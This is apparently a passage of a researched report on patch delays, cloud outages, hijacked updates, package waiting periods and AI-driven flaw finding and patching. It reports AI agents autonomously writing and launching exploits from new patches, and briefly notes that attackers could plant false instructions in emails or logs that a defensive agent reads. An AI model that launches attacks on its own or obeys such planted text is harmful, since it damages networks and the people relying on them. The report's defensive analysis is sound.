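| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Kill switch exposed an old error | 25 minutes | 28% of web traffic served | Yes, indirectly |
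| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Cleanup job removed addresses in use | 6 hours | About 25% of the address blocks that customers had brought to Cloudflare | None reported |
| Google, October 2026 | Power failure | About 6 hours | Banks, courts and hospitals in the UK | No |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | July fix failed under heavy load | Nearly 24 hours | 450 million users in more than 70 countries | Unclear |

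Only one of the six outages, the shortest, is confirmed to be connected to a security fix. Faster fixing may still be causing more outages, but showing this would require counting changes as well as failures. For example, a provider could publish how many urgent fixes it released each month and how many it had to reverse.

### Are hosted services down more often?

A Microsoft outage in November 2026 disrupted email for hosted customers but not for those who ran Exchange Server themselves, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide*. The ProxyLogon attacks in 2021 had affected customers who ran their own servers, not hosted ones. The hosted customers in 2026 included courts, hospitals and transport agencies, and the UK's National Pharmacy Association warned that the outage could slow prescriptions.

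These cases can't show whether cloud hosting is more reliable on average than running one's own servers, because a day-long Exchange Online outage gets worldwide news coverage, while the failure of one company's mail server seldom gets any. Provider reports cover only outages of hosted services.

This Exchange Online outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, or about 0.27% of a year. A company that restarts its own mail server for an hour each month loses 12 hours a year, so another 12 hours of breakdowns would bring its downtime above that of the outage. A small firm could easily lose that much to one failed disk. But it can do its restarts at night, while Microsoft's outage covered a full working day in much of the world. In a year without a major outage, the hosted service would probably have much less downtime than the company's own server.

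The answer also depends on the provider's region. AWS lists seven major events from August 2019 to October 2025, five in Northern Virginia and two in Tokyo. Northern Virginia is the most popular region, according to InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025), so a failure there harms more customers and is more likely to count as major. Still, a company with no reason to host there might do better in another region.

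A fair comparison would follow similar companies, some using a hosted version of a product and others running it themselves, and count the hours each could not use it, including during planned restarts and recovery from break-ins. If recovery time were left out, a company could look very reliable just because it never stops to install patches.

### What providers can change

Cloudflare's plan after its two outages included sending out settings in stages, as it already did with new versions of its programs. Those versions go first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, starting with users of the free service. Cloudflare has since built a tool called Snapstone, which it says gives changes to settings a gradual rollout, health monitoring and automatic rollback by default. The company had aimed to finish the plan by the end of March 2026, so the February outage came while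 the work was still going on.

Cloudflare also plans to make failures less damaging. When the bot-detection program could not read its file in November, Cloudflare could have let visitors through without a bot score instead of returning errors. Engineers call this *failing open*. It suits bot detection, where the worst result is some unwanted traffic. It is riskier for a firewall, because attacks get through too, and a site that relies on an edge rule might be exposed to a flaw it has not patched. Cloudflare says some services will probably let customers choose. For example, an online shop might choose to stay online and a bank to go offline.

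The plan also covers emergency access. During both outages, Cloudflare's own security checks slowed staff trying to reach the tools they needed. It is hard to make such access quicker for engineers in an emergency without also making it easier for intruders.

AWS switched off the faulty address automation worldwide until it could correct the error. It also promised to limit how much capacity its traffic-balancing system can remove at once, and to slow incoming work when queues grow. Limits like these would help against failures that spread through overload, even when nobody knows the original defect.

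### Spreading the risk across regions and providers

Customers can reduce their dependence on one region by keeping a copy of their service in another. During the AWS outage, customers who had copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Northern Virginia arrived late. But a company that runs its service evenly in two regions and wants to survive the loss of one has to keep half of its capacity idle in normal times, or a third if it uses three regions.

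Regions are also less independent than they look. AWS customers worldwide could not use one kind of login for Redshift, a data analysis service, because it checked those logins in Northern Virginia. Cloudflare's settings reached every affected region at once, and Microsoft's barriers between regions failed to contain the overload. Customers of a hosted service such as Exchange Online cannot bypass the provider's gateway either.

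Suppose each of two regions is down 0.1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.0001% of the time. If a tenth of each region's downtime comes from a cause that hits both, they are down together about 0.01% of the time, which is 100 times as often. A second region would still be worth having, because it would cut the company's downtime by about 90%, compared with 99.9% if the failures were independent.

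A second provider protects against mistakes that reach all of the first provider's regions. It works best for simple services. For example, a website can use two companies to carry its traffic and direct visitors to whichever is working. This has to be set up in advance, because customers may be unable to change their settings during an outage. When Cloudflare had an outage in November 2025, its login page depended on one of the services that had failed, so customers who were not already logged in and had no API key could not change their settings.

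Switching away from Cloudflare also removes its filters. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions that companies should ask about their response to the November outage, such as who approved emergency routing changes, whether staff moved work to unapproved services, and whether anyone has since reversed these changes. If a site owner had bypassed Cloudflare on 5 December without patching React, the site would have come back online during an attack campaign with no edge rule to filter its traffic.

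For complicated services, a second provider is much less practical. The experts CyberCube and Munich Re surveyed doubted that companies could move between cloud providers during an outage. To switch email providers, for example, a company would need up-to-date copies of its mailboxes, accounts and permissions at the second provider. A cheaper option is a small standby service that can send and receive new messages for a few days but doesn't hold the old ones. Either way, the company has another supplier to secure and another set of accounts that attackers could break into.

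### Supervising critical suppliers

Individual customers have little influence over a provider as large as AWS or Microsoft, and the failure of such a provider could stop many banks at once. Financial regulators have therefore started to supervise these providers directly.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, consider whether they depend too much on one supplier, and plan how to leave suppliers that support important functions. European authorities also designate certain suppliers as critical, and can demand documents from them, inspect them and recommend changes. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, included AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

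A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue, or about $2.7 million a day for a company with $100 billion in yearly revenue. An outage alone does not trigger this penalty. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national authorities can ultimately make financial firms stop using it. That threat is not very credible for a provider that many banks rely on, because carrying it out could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

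The UK has a separate regime for *critical third parties*, under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Treasury decides which suppliers it covers. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators set the rules, which took effect in January 2025. Designated suppliers must identify what their services depend on, test how they would cope with severe disruption, and report major incidents to the regulators and to the financial firms they serve.

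Supervisors could usefully ask, for example, whether any changes can reach every server without a staged rollout, or whether one region relies on another for logins. They could also require providers to rehearse restarting an overloaded service, which both AWS and Microsoft struggled to do. They are much less likely to find a defect like the one in Microsoft's July fix, which Microsoft's own tests missed. Both regimes also cover only suppliers to the financial sector. Hospitals, courts and pharmacies may benefit when a provider improves a service they share with banks, but neither regime gives them a supervisor of their own.

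## Hijacked updates and breached providers

The CrowdStrike crash and the cloud outages were accidents, but an attacker can also make many customers fail at once on purpose by breaking into a supplier and using its update system, or the keys to its hosted service, against them. Pushed updates suit this well because customers have agreed in advance to run whatever the supplier sends.

### Attacks through the supplier

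In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hijacked the updates of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. The false update installed NotPetya, a worm that made computers unusable. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not bring the files back. NotPetya spread through the internal networks of multinational companies and crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, among others. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

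Slow patching helped NotPetya spread, because one of its methods used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. But it also spread using passwords collected from infected machines, so a company that had fully patched Windows could still lose its network because one office ran M.E.Doc.

In the SolarWinds breach of 2020, attackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the system that built Orion, SolarWinds' program for monitoring networks, and added a backdoor. SolarWinds signed the result and released it as a normal update, which reached some 18,000 organisations, according to *Realistic Patch Management Tips, Post-SolarWinds* (Peters, 2021). The US government later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the attackers had gone on to exploit, or about 0.6% of those who received the update. The rest escaped because the attackers wanted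 secrets from a few organisations and did not want to be noticed. An attacker who wanted to cause damage, as NotPetya's makers did, could have hit all 18,000.

In 2023 a Chinese espionage group read the email of senior US officials on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The group had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens, which a mail server accepts as proof that a user has already logged in. With the key, the group could make its own tokens. Industrial Cyber's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion (CSRB)* gives the number of victims as 22 organisations and over 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

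The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reviewed the intrusion independently, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident*. The Board found that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred", as quoted in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024). It blamed a series of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate for a company so central to other people's security. One error was that Microsoft, which used to replace these keys by hand, stopped doing so in 2021 after a replacement caused a major outage. The 2016 key therefore still worked two years after Microsoft should have retired it.

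Customers could not have prevented this theft by patching faster or slower, because they had nothing to install. They could at most detect it, and the State Department did so because it paid extra for detailed access logs and had set up its own alert.

### A security program as the way in

The most recent well-documented case involves a much smaller supplier, OPSShield, which makes cPGuard, a security program for web hosting servers. On 2 November 2026 an attacker uploaded malicious versions of cPGuard to the storage that customers' servers fetch updates from. In just over 70 minutes, about 2,950 servers installed one and ran it with full control of the machine, according to Zorz (2026), in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*. The malicious versions copied passwords and keys and left a hidden way back in. The attacker also took the contact details and scrambled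 passwords of about 7,900 customers from OPSShield's billing server.

A staged rollout protects less well against theft than against faults, because a program that quietly copies files causes no crashes for the vendor to detect. A staged rollout would still have slowed the spread. If the update servers had offered the new version to only 1% of machines in the first two hours, about 30 would have installed it. This works only if the attacker can't also change the percentage.

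OPSShield says the attacker took about ten hours to get from the first probe to the false update, and sees this speed as a sign that attackers use AI tools. That may be right, but OPSShield had just lost its customers' keys, which gave it some reason to stress how capable the attacker was. It did not yet know how the attacker had got the upload key.

### Install at once or wait

A customer who installs every update immediately is safest against n-days and most exposed to a tampered release. Fabio Massacci, one of the researchers who later replayed real hacking campaigns against different update policies, drew a radical conclusion from SolarWinds. In Massacci (2021), in *The Right to Stay Unpatched and the Need to Design for Failures*, the argument has three parts:

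1. Most customers gain little from most updates. The first tampered release of Orion contained fixes for 9 of its 38 components, so a customer who used none of the nine had no need of it. Customers who stayed on the previous version did not receive the malicious code.
2. Old software is sometimes safer, because researchers tend to find flaws in the latest version and the faulty code may not exist in earlier ones. A flaw that came to light in the Tomcat web server in 2014, for example, was absent from the code of 2011.
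3. Software should be able to fail safely. Someone who breaks into a network-mapping tool should be able to spoil the maps but not take over the company's logins.

Massacci therefore wants regulators to give customers a legal right to leave software unpatched, and to make vendors liable when damage spreads beyond the flawed component. Vendors would then have to separate security fixes from new features and build stronger barriers inside their products.

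SolarWinds is a poor example for the first part, though. The first tampered version came out on 26 March 2020 and clean replacements followed on 14 and 15 December, so a customer would have had to hold back every release for nearly nine months to be sure of avoiding it. Di Tizio and colleagues' replay suggests that even a one-month delay is dangerous. Massacci's own table of Orion releases also shows that older versions were vulnerable to a second attack, SUPERNOVA, which did not depend on the tampered update.

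Trent Jaeger, who replied to Massacci in the same article, pointed out that the attackers could have put their code into a major new version just as easily as into an update. Vendors also told Jaeger that they deliberately mix repairs with new features so that attackers cannot easily find the repairs, a reason for bundling that its critics tend to overlook. The separate security updates that the Cyber Resilience Act calls for would remove this protection, though it is probably weaker now that AI tools can quickly compare two versions of a program.

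Under the liability proposal, if a customer refuses a patch and an attacker uses the flaw to reach the rest of the network, the vendor would pay for the damage even though its patch would have prevented it. A court could reduce the vendor's share, but then the right to refuse patches would be worth less to the customer.

### Waiting periods for open-source packages

Shorter waits make more sense for open-source packages, the ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as npm. Anyone who takes over a package author's account can publish a malicious version, and automatic tools may fetch it within minutes. In March 2026 North Korean hackers did this to axios, which has over 100 million downloads a week. Vanderlee and Carrera (2026) report for Google, in *Batten Down Your Packages*, that the registry removed the malicious versions within three hours. At the average rate,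 people would download axios about 1.8 million times in three hours, although many of those downloads are of older versions.

People usually discover malicious releases quickly, so a developer can avoid most of them by waiting a few days before installing a new release. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and produced 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Waiting one day would have blocked 36 of the 41, and waiting seven days would have blocked 40. The longest known lifetime was two and a half days, so waiting three days would have blocked as many as waiting seven.

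William Woodruff, whose November 2025 blog post made the idea popular, found a lower success rate. Eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined lasted less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). The ten included the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool, which an attacker planted after slowly winning its maintainer's trust. Neither figure covers undiscovered attacks, which a wait of a few days is least likely to stop.

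Software companies have quickly adopted waiting periods for updates. In July 2026 GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates, except for security fixes. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a package's own author or a compromised build system. Microsoft's code editor VS Code began waiting two hours before updating extensions, according to SC Media's *Supply chain*. Two hours looks too short, since more than half of the releases in Santos-Grueiro's sample lasted longer.

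Before GitHub changed the default, few projects chose to delay updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) looked at 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. In the first ten months that the option was available, 135 of them (9%) set a waiting period, most often seven days. Many did so because an automatic checker had warned them. This agrees with the evidence on Windows Update, where changing the default also did far more than leaving the choice to users.

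### Somebody has to go first

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Cal Paterson objects that waiting to install a package works only if other people install it first and get hacked. According to *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026), Woodruff replied that those who go first are mostly security companies, which scan new packages and profit from finding malicious ones.

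How much this matters depends on who finds the attacks. If victims find them, and the speed of discovery is proportional to the number of people who install immediately, then having nine in ten users wait would make a typical malicious release last about 31 hours instead of 3.1. A one-day wait would then be too short for a typical release, though a three-day wait would usually still work. If scanners find the attacks, waiting doesn't change how long detection takes. The question has become more pressing with GitHub's new default, because Dependabot accounts for more than 65% of such update activity on GitHub, according to a figure cited by Tanaka and colleagues.

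Paterson would rather have the registry hold every new release for a few days before the public can download it. Scanners and volunteers could inspect it during that time, and the registry could notify the package's authors, who would notice a release they had not made. Debian, a free operating system, has long held packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing version. This seems the better design, because it protects people who never change a setting and does not require anyone to be the first victim. Woodruff agrees that it would be better, but doubts that developers would give up instant publication now that they are used to it.

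Both designs need an exception for urgent fixes. React, for example, is an npm package, and a site that waited three days to install the React fix would have stayed vulnerable for about 42 hours after the exploit code became public. *YUL* (2026), a study of how AI coding agents choose packages, notes that delaying ordinary updates also lengthens the time a project runs on an outdated version.

However, an attacker may try to use the exception. Readers of Brockmeier's article pointed out that if authors can mark their own releases as urgent, so can somebody with a stolen account. The exception should therefore depend on a person or organisation that the package's author does not control, such as a security team that has checked the report of the flaw. It will still miss fixes that nobody has labelled, including those that vendors hide among new features.

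### Protecting the update channel

Waiting to install an update relies on somebody noticing the attack. Four technical measures make the update channel itself harder to abuse, and each stops a different attack.

Signing stops outsiders from replacing an update on its way to the customer, but some vendors still don't use it. *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* (Martin and Greig, 2026) reports that from April to July 2026 hackers repeatedly changed a settings file on the update servers of AOMEI, which makes a backup program for Windows, so that customers' computers downloaded malware instead of the vendor's content. The program did not check that the file was genuine, according to *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (Santharam, Kumar D and Somasundaram, 2026). SC Media's *Linux Threat Hunting* describes another recent case, in which attackers diverted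 internet traffic and servers could receive altered updates because the update program did not check signatures. Signing would have blocked both attacks unless the attackers had the key. It did not help SolarWinds' customers, because SolarWinds itself signed the tampered files.

*Reproducible builds* address that weakness. A build system turns source code into the files that customers install. With a reproducible build, anyone who starts from the same source code gets files that are identical down to the last bit. A second team can therefore build the program on separate machines and compare the results. If an intruder has changed the first build system, as at SolarWinds, the files will differ. This does not help if the malicious code is already in the source, since both teams will build the same malicious program. A commercial vendor also has to show its source code to someone else or pay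 for a second, well-separated build system of its own.

*Public release logs* make secret releases difficult. The vendor enters a fingerprint of every release in a public list, and the update client rejects any file that is not on it. Each version of the list depends on all earlier entries, so the operator cannot remove one without outsiders noticing. An attacker who wants to send a special version to a single target has to publish its fingerprint. The AOMEI attackers restored the genuine file after a few minutes each time, which hid their work from anyone who checked the server later. With a log, each change would have left a permanent entry. A log does not stop a bad release by itself, so someone at the vendor has to watch it and react to entries that the company did not make.

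*Divided keys* protect against the theft of a single key by requiring, for example, that two of three people sign an update before the client accepts it. If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing any given key in a year, independently of the others, the chance of stealing at least two is about 0.03%. The risk is higher if one break-in gives access to several keys, for instance because all three signers use the same company login. Requiring two signatures need not delay urgent fixes much. If each signer is available within an hour 95% of the time, at least two of the three are available 99.3% of the time, compared with 86% for all three. Divided keys would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the build was tampered with before it was signed, and three honest signers would have approved it too.

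A vendor can also keep its keys in hardware that signs files without revealing the keys. An intruder could then misuse the keys only while inside the vendor's systems, because they could not copy them for later use.

Strict checks can block genuine patches too. Some packages carry a signed record of the system that built them, and the installation tool pnpm has an optional rule that blocks a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than an earlier release's. Santos-Grueiro found that the rule would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, although the attackers could have got 15 of those past it by adding evidence of their own. The rule also stopped 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages from installing. Fourteen of those failures were caused by a single release, a real security fix that its author had published by hand.

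### How common hijacked updates are

Hijacked vendor updates seem to be much rarer than attacks on unpatched flaws, but nobody appears to have counted both in the same group of organisations. Vanderlee and Carrera found only a handful of cases in 2025 and early 2026 in which attackers tampered with a vendor's code or update system, and most were espionage against a few chosen targets. The AOMEI and cPGuard cases became public after they wrote. CISA has listed well over a thousand exploited flaws since 2021, more than 200 a year, but attackers used many of these before a patch existed. The list also doesn't include the number of victims for each flaw. CNCF, a foundation for cloud software, keeps a public catalogue of supply-chain attacks, but it counts hijacked release systems together with packages whose names imitate popular ones, so its totals don't show how common hijacked updates are.

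The replayed hacking campaigns allow a rough comparison of the two risks. By the earlier estimate, a customer who starts holding back all vendor updates for a month would let in about one more campaign in ten. The wait would be worthwhile only if at least one campaign in ten came through a hijacked update that somebody exposed within that month. SolarWinds would not count, because it took almost nine months to discover. I doubt the real share is anywhere near one in ten.

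One hijacked update can do enormous damage, so the comparison has to include cost as well as frequency. If an attack on the scale of NotPetya happens once a decade, it costs an average of $1 billion a year, as much as about 2,000 ransomware attacks of the average size in At-Bay's claims. There are probably more than 2,000 ransomware attacks a year, but many do not depend on a missing patch, so hijacked updates and missing patches may be closer in total cost than in number of attacks.

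Hijacked open-source packages are more common. GitHub published more than 6,500 warnings about malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, but most of these packages were probably malicious from the start, so they could not have reached anybody as an update. Santos-Grueiro counted 33 incidents in about three and a half years, in which attackers took over 1,654 established packages. That is nine or ten incidents a year on one registry, and a single worm can account for hundreds of packages. A project with a thousand packages therefore has good reason to wait three days before installing routine updates. But a hospital that holds back its Windows patches for a month probably makes itself less safe.

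## AI-written fixes and AI-run defences delivered from the centre

A hospital's administrators are the last of several people who can delay a patch. Before they can install it, somebody has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, and write, review and release a fix. During 2026, AI models took over much of the work of finding flaws and a growing share of the work of writing fixes, so more of the remaining delay now comes from steps that need a person's time or permission.

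*Institutional lag* occurs when an organisation's procedures, incentives, budget or authority delay its adoption of an available defence. Vendors and cloud providers could use AI to avoid some of this delay through channels they already have, such as pushed updates and edge rules. How much they can avoid depends on whose approval they can do without.

### Chrome and open-source software in 2026

Google controls nearly every step of patching for Chrome, and AI has greatly increased the number of security bugs it fixes there. According to Google, versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. That is an average of 536 per version, compared with fewer than 47 before.

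AI models now draft fixes for most of Chrome's flaws. One agent, an AI system that works through a task in many steps, writes several candidate fixes. A second agent picks the best one, reviews it and sends it back for changes. Other agents write tests for the different systems Chrome runs on, which can save a developer weeks. A developer then reviews the fix. AI also sorts incoming bug reports, which used to take a person from 5 to more than 30 minutes each. Google needed the help because by March it had received more reports than in the whole of 2025.

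To get all these fixes to users, Google was moving to two-week versions and piloting two security updates a week instead of one. A fix that is ready on a random day waits an average of 3.5 days with weekly updates and 1.75 days with two a week. But a user who restarts the browser every two weeks adds an average of 7 days to both figures, so the extra update only shortens the total wait from 10.5 days to 8.75. For somebody who restarts every two days, it would fall from 4.5 days to 2.75. Waiting for a restart is therefore one of the main delays left, which is why Google wants to patch most of the browser without one.

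In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, launched Project Glasswing. It gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Partners that own their code could act on the results quickly. For example, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

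Volunteers maintain many of the open-source projects. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%), according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Many of the reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic had probably missed some fixes released without an announcement. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to slow down.

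Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, compared with one to two days for Chrome. The two-week average is probably too low, because it can only include flaws that have been patched.

Later figures cover flaws of every severity, so they are not comparable with the 75 out of 530. Coopersmith (2026) quotes the May totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

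| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled. Maintainers received about 149 new reports and patched about 23 flaws in an average week between the two dates. The 90-day period cannot explain most of this, because even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, more than five months earlier, they would cover only 39% of those flaws.

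The backlog is less dangerous than it looks. No outside security firm checked 3,225 of the 5,087 reports before they went to maintainers, so some of those must be false alarms. Maintainers may also leave a real bug unfixed if attackers cannot normally reach the code. But users may not have installed many of the 629 patches yet.

Anthropic also has a backlog. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 reports after such a review. Up to 4,100 confirmed flaws may still be waiting to be reported, although some duplicate flaws that maintainers already know about. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits its pace.

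Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is much more critical of the project. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), he counts only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings, and only 15 new ones since early September. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's own count of 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better estimate of patches. Dividing either by 37,966 is unfair to the maintainers, since most of those findings are candidates that nobody has sent them.

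Garrity's criticism of the reports' quality is harder to answer. Maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine. VulnCheck sells data about flaws and has a reason to make a rival source look bad, but overloaded maintainers would be right to resent a false-alarm rate like that.

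Garrity also points out that attackers are known to have used only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic found, and concludes that the danger was exaggerated. The number could also be low because maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers found them, which was the purpose of the project.

### Attacks made from patches

AI also speeds up attackers' work. In November 2026 Google described an operation in which AI agents turned newly released patches into working attacks and launched them with no human involved, according to Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Google's analysts had not seen this before. The finding comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

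This is only one operation, but Google could study it because its operators had left a server exposed. More careful groups may be doing the same thing unnoticed. Markovic also mentions large amounts of AI-written attack code that does not work but still takes defenders time to check.

Google's figures for the year support this. The numbers of published flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August. Attackers used 22 zero-days in August, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. Defenders can prevent zero-day attacks by finding and fixing the flaws first, but not by patching faster.

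If AI shortens the time from patch to attack, staged rollouts become riskier. With Chrome's four desktop stages spaced six hours apart, every machine can get an update within 18 hours, which is less than the 30 hours that real exploit code for the React flaw took to appear. If attackers needed only three hours, 5% of machines could have the update in time. The vendor would have to rush the rollout or leave most customers exposed, unless a network provider already had a filter in place when the patch came out.

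### AI-written patches through existing channels

The most cautious kind of central AI defence uses AI to write patches and the normal channels to deliver them. For pushed updates, this removes no approval step beyond those the customer has already given up. It saves time on the vendor's side, but the patch still needs a developer's review, tests, the vendor's signature, a staged rollout and sometimes a restart to take effect.

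This form has the best evidence. Besides Chrome and Firefox, the evidence includes Anthropic's Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes. Customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, or about 700 a week. The open-source maintainers patched 23 a week, but nobody has matched the two groups of flaws for severity or difficulty. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. That fits the contrast between Chrome and the rest of Glasswing. Writing a patch is no longer the slowest step, and projects patch quickly if whoever finds the flaw can also approve the fix.

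Several companies are trying to bring the same advantage to open-source software by setting up clearinghouses. *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (SC Media, 2026) reports that Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies, had processed over 20,000 findings by June 2026 and written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects. Athena removes duplicates, sends maintainers their reports in batches and rebuilds the affected software in a hardened form before the flaws become public. The software company Red Hat runs a similar clearinghouse called Lightwell. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Lightwell had dealt with 400 flaws by October and was open to all Red Hat customers.

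A clearinghouse that ships its own hardened copy of a program does not have to wait for the original maintainer's approval. However, its customers have to get the software from the clearinghouse and trust it as their supplier, while everybody else still waits for the maintainer. An attacker could also get hold of the hardened copy and compare it with the public version, which would open a patch gap for everyone outside the scheme.

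Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* drops a different check, human review, and sends reports straight from the model to projects that sign up. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), people had been able to review only about 6,000 of over 29,000 candidate flaws. Skipping that review removes Anthropic's bottleneck but shifts the work to maintainers, who were the other bottleneck. Anthropic intends the service for projects that can already keep up with serious reports, and acknowledges that many others are overwhelmed.

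More patches also mean more chances to break something. If one fix in 1,000 causes a fault that users notice, a version with 47 fixes has about a 5% chance of containing such a fault, and a version with 536 has about a 41% chance. AI-written tests may reduce the fault rate, but it would have to fall by a factor of more than eleven to keep the risk per version the same. Vendors that fix flaws at this pace therefore have a greater need for staged rollouts, but faster attackers make it more dangerous for customers in the later stages to wait.

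Chrome and its sister projects depend on more than 2,300 outside software components, and Google is starting to update all of those in Chrome automatically to the latest version. This brings in security fixes quickly, but it could also bring in a hijacked release before anyone has spotted it. Google says it will check for signs of such risks first.

### AI-written filters and detection rules

An edge rule or a detection rule can take effect before the vendor has released a patch or the customer has installed one. Only the provider has to approve the rule's release. Cloudflare's customers, for example, had agreed in advance to let it filter their traffic, so its React rule needed no further permission from them.

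AI is also well suited to writing rules that block attacks. A model that can turn a patch into an attack should be able to write a rule that blocks the attack, and then test the rule against harmless traffic. A provider that gets a confidential warning, as Cloudflare did with React, can write and test the rule before the patch is public. Google's analysts say that attackers' tools for automated break-ins "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, at least for now.

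However, there is little evidence that this works. The React case shows how quickly a central rule can protect customers, but not that AI writes good rules. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal broke into a customer's email account. This is a single success chosen by the model's maker. It is still interesting because fraud accounts for most of the email claims that insurers see, and no patch would have prevented this attempt.

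False alarms are likely to be the main drawback. On a website that gets 10 million requests a day, a rule that wrongly blocks one legitimate request in 100,000 would block 100 a day, which the owner might never notice. But if AI makes rules so easy to write that the provider keeps 500 such rules running, and each blocks different requests, the site loses 50,000 legitimate requests a day. Providers would therefore need to retire a rule once the customer has patched, but they often can't tell whether that has happened.

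A bad rule can also do far more harm than blocking a few visitors, as CrowdStrike's did. Staged rollouts are still the remedy, but skipping them becomes more tempting when AI writes rules faster. The provider could design its release system so that no rule can skip the first stage, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Agents that can act in customers' systems

The most ambitious proposal is to give an AI agent standing authority to act inside the customer's network. It could install patches from many vendors, change unsafe settings, replace weak passwords and disconnect a machine that seems to be under attack. The agent would address problems that no vendor's update covers and that many companies leave unfixed for months.

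Such an agent doesn't need approval for each change, but somebody with authority over the network still has to grant it accounts and permissions. Central delivery therefore replaces hundreds of small decisions with one large one. That should help an organisation whose staff agree with patching but never find the time. It will help less if the organisation is slow to make large decisions, like the Australian health agency that took 11 months to replace an old browser.

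About two-fifths of the reasons for delay in that agency's records were poor coordination or waiting for someone's input. An AI agent might have eliminated some of these delays by chasing replies, matching patches to servers and rescheduling missed slots. But it could not decide on a hospital's behalf that a ward can manage without its records for 20 minutes.

There is little direct evidence that agents can do this work safely. Markovic writes that attackers have begun to let AI agents carry out whole stages of live break-ins, so agents can evidently find their way around unfamiliar networks. This evidence is only indirect, because a defender has to keep every network running, while an attacker can try a thousand, succeed in ten and not care what broke in the others.

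Google's bug-finding agents read Chrome's source code on locked-down machines without general internet access, and Google strictly limits their ability to change the system or open other files. If a company with Google's expertise takes these precautions with agents that only read code, a hospital should hesitate before giving an agent control over live servers.

Even a reliable agent will make mistakes if it serves many customers. An agent that takes 20 actions a day for each of 1,000 customers, and makes a harmful change once in 10,000 actions, will make two harmful changes a day. Human administrators make mistakes too, and perhaps more of them. The greater worry is that copies of one agent may all make the same mistake on the same day, for example after misreading a new kind of log entry. Attackers could also try to cause this by planting false instructions in the emails or logs that the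 agent reads.

A customer could reduce the risk by limiting the agent to actions that are easy to undo, such as blocking a connection for an hour or installing a patch on a server with a working backup. A person would handle actions that are harder to undo, such as deleting accounts or changing a medical device, so some of the old delay would return.

### How much lag central delivery can remove

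The argument for central delivery starts with how slowly customers install patches by hand. AI is multiplying the number of patches, but administrators have no more time to install them. Palo Alto Networks, which makes security equipment, put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release in the spring of 2026, according to Anthropic's account of Glasswing. A customer who was barely keeping up would fall further behind with each release.

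A serious open-source flaw took two weeks to patch in Anthropic's data, and companies took a median of 43 days to finish installing a patch in Verizon's. Adding the two gives a rough total of 57 days, most of it for installation.

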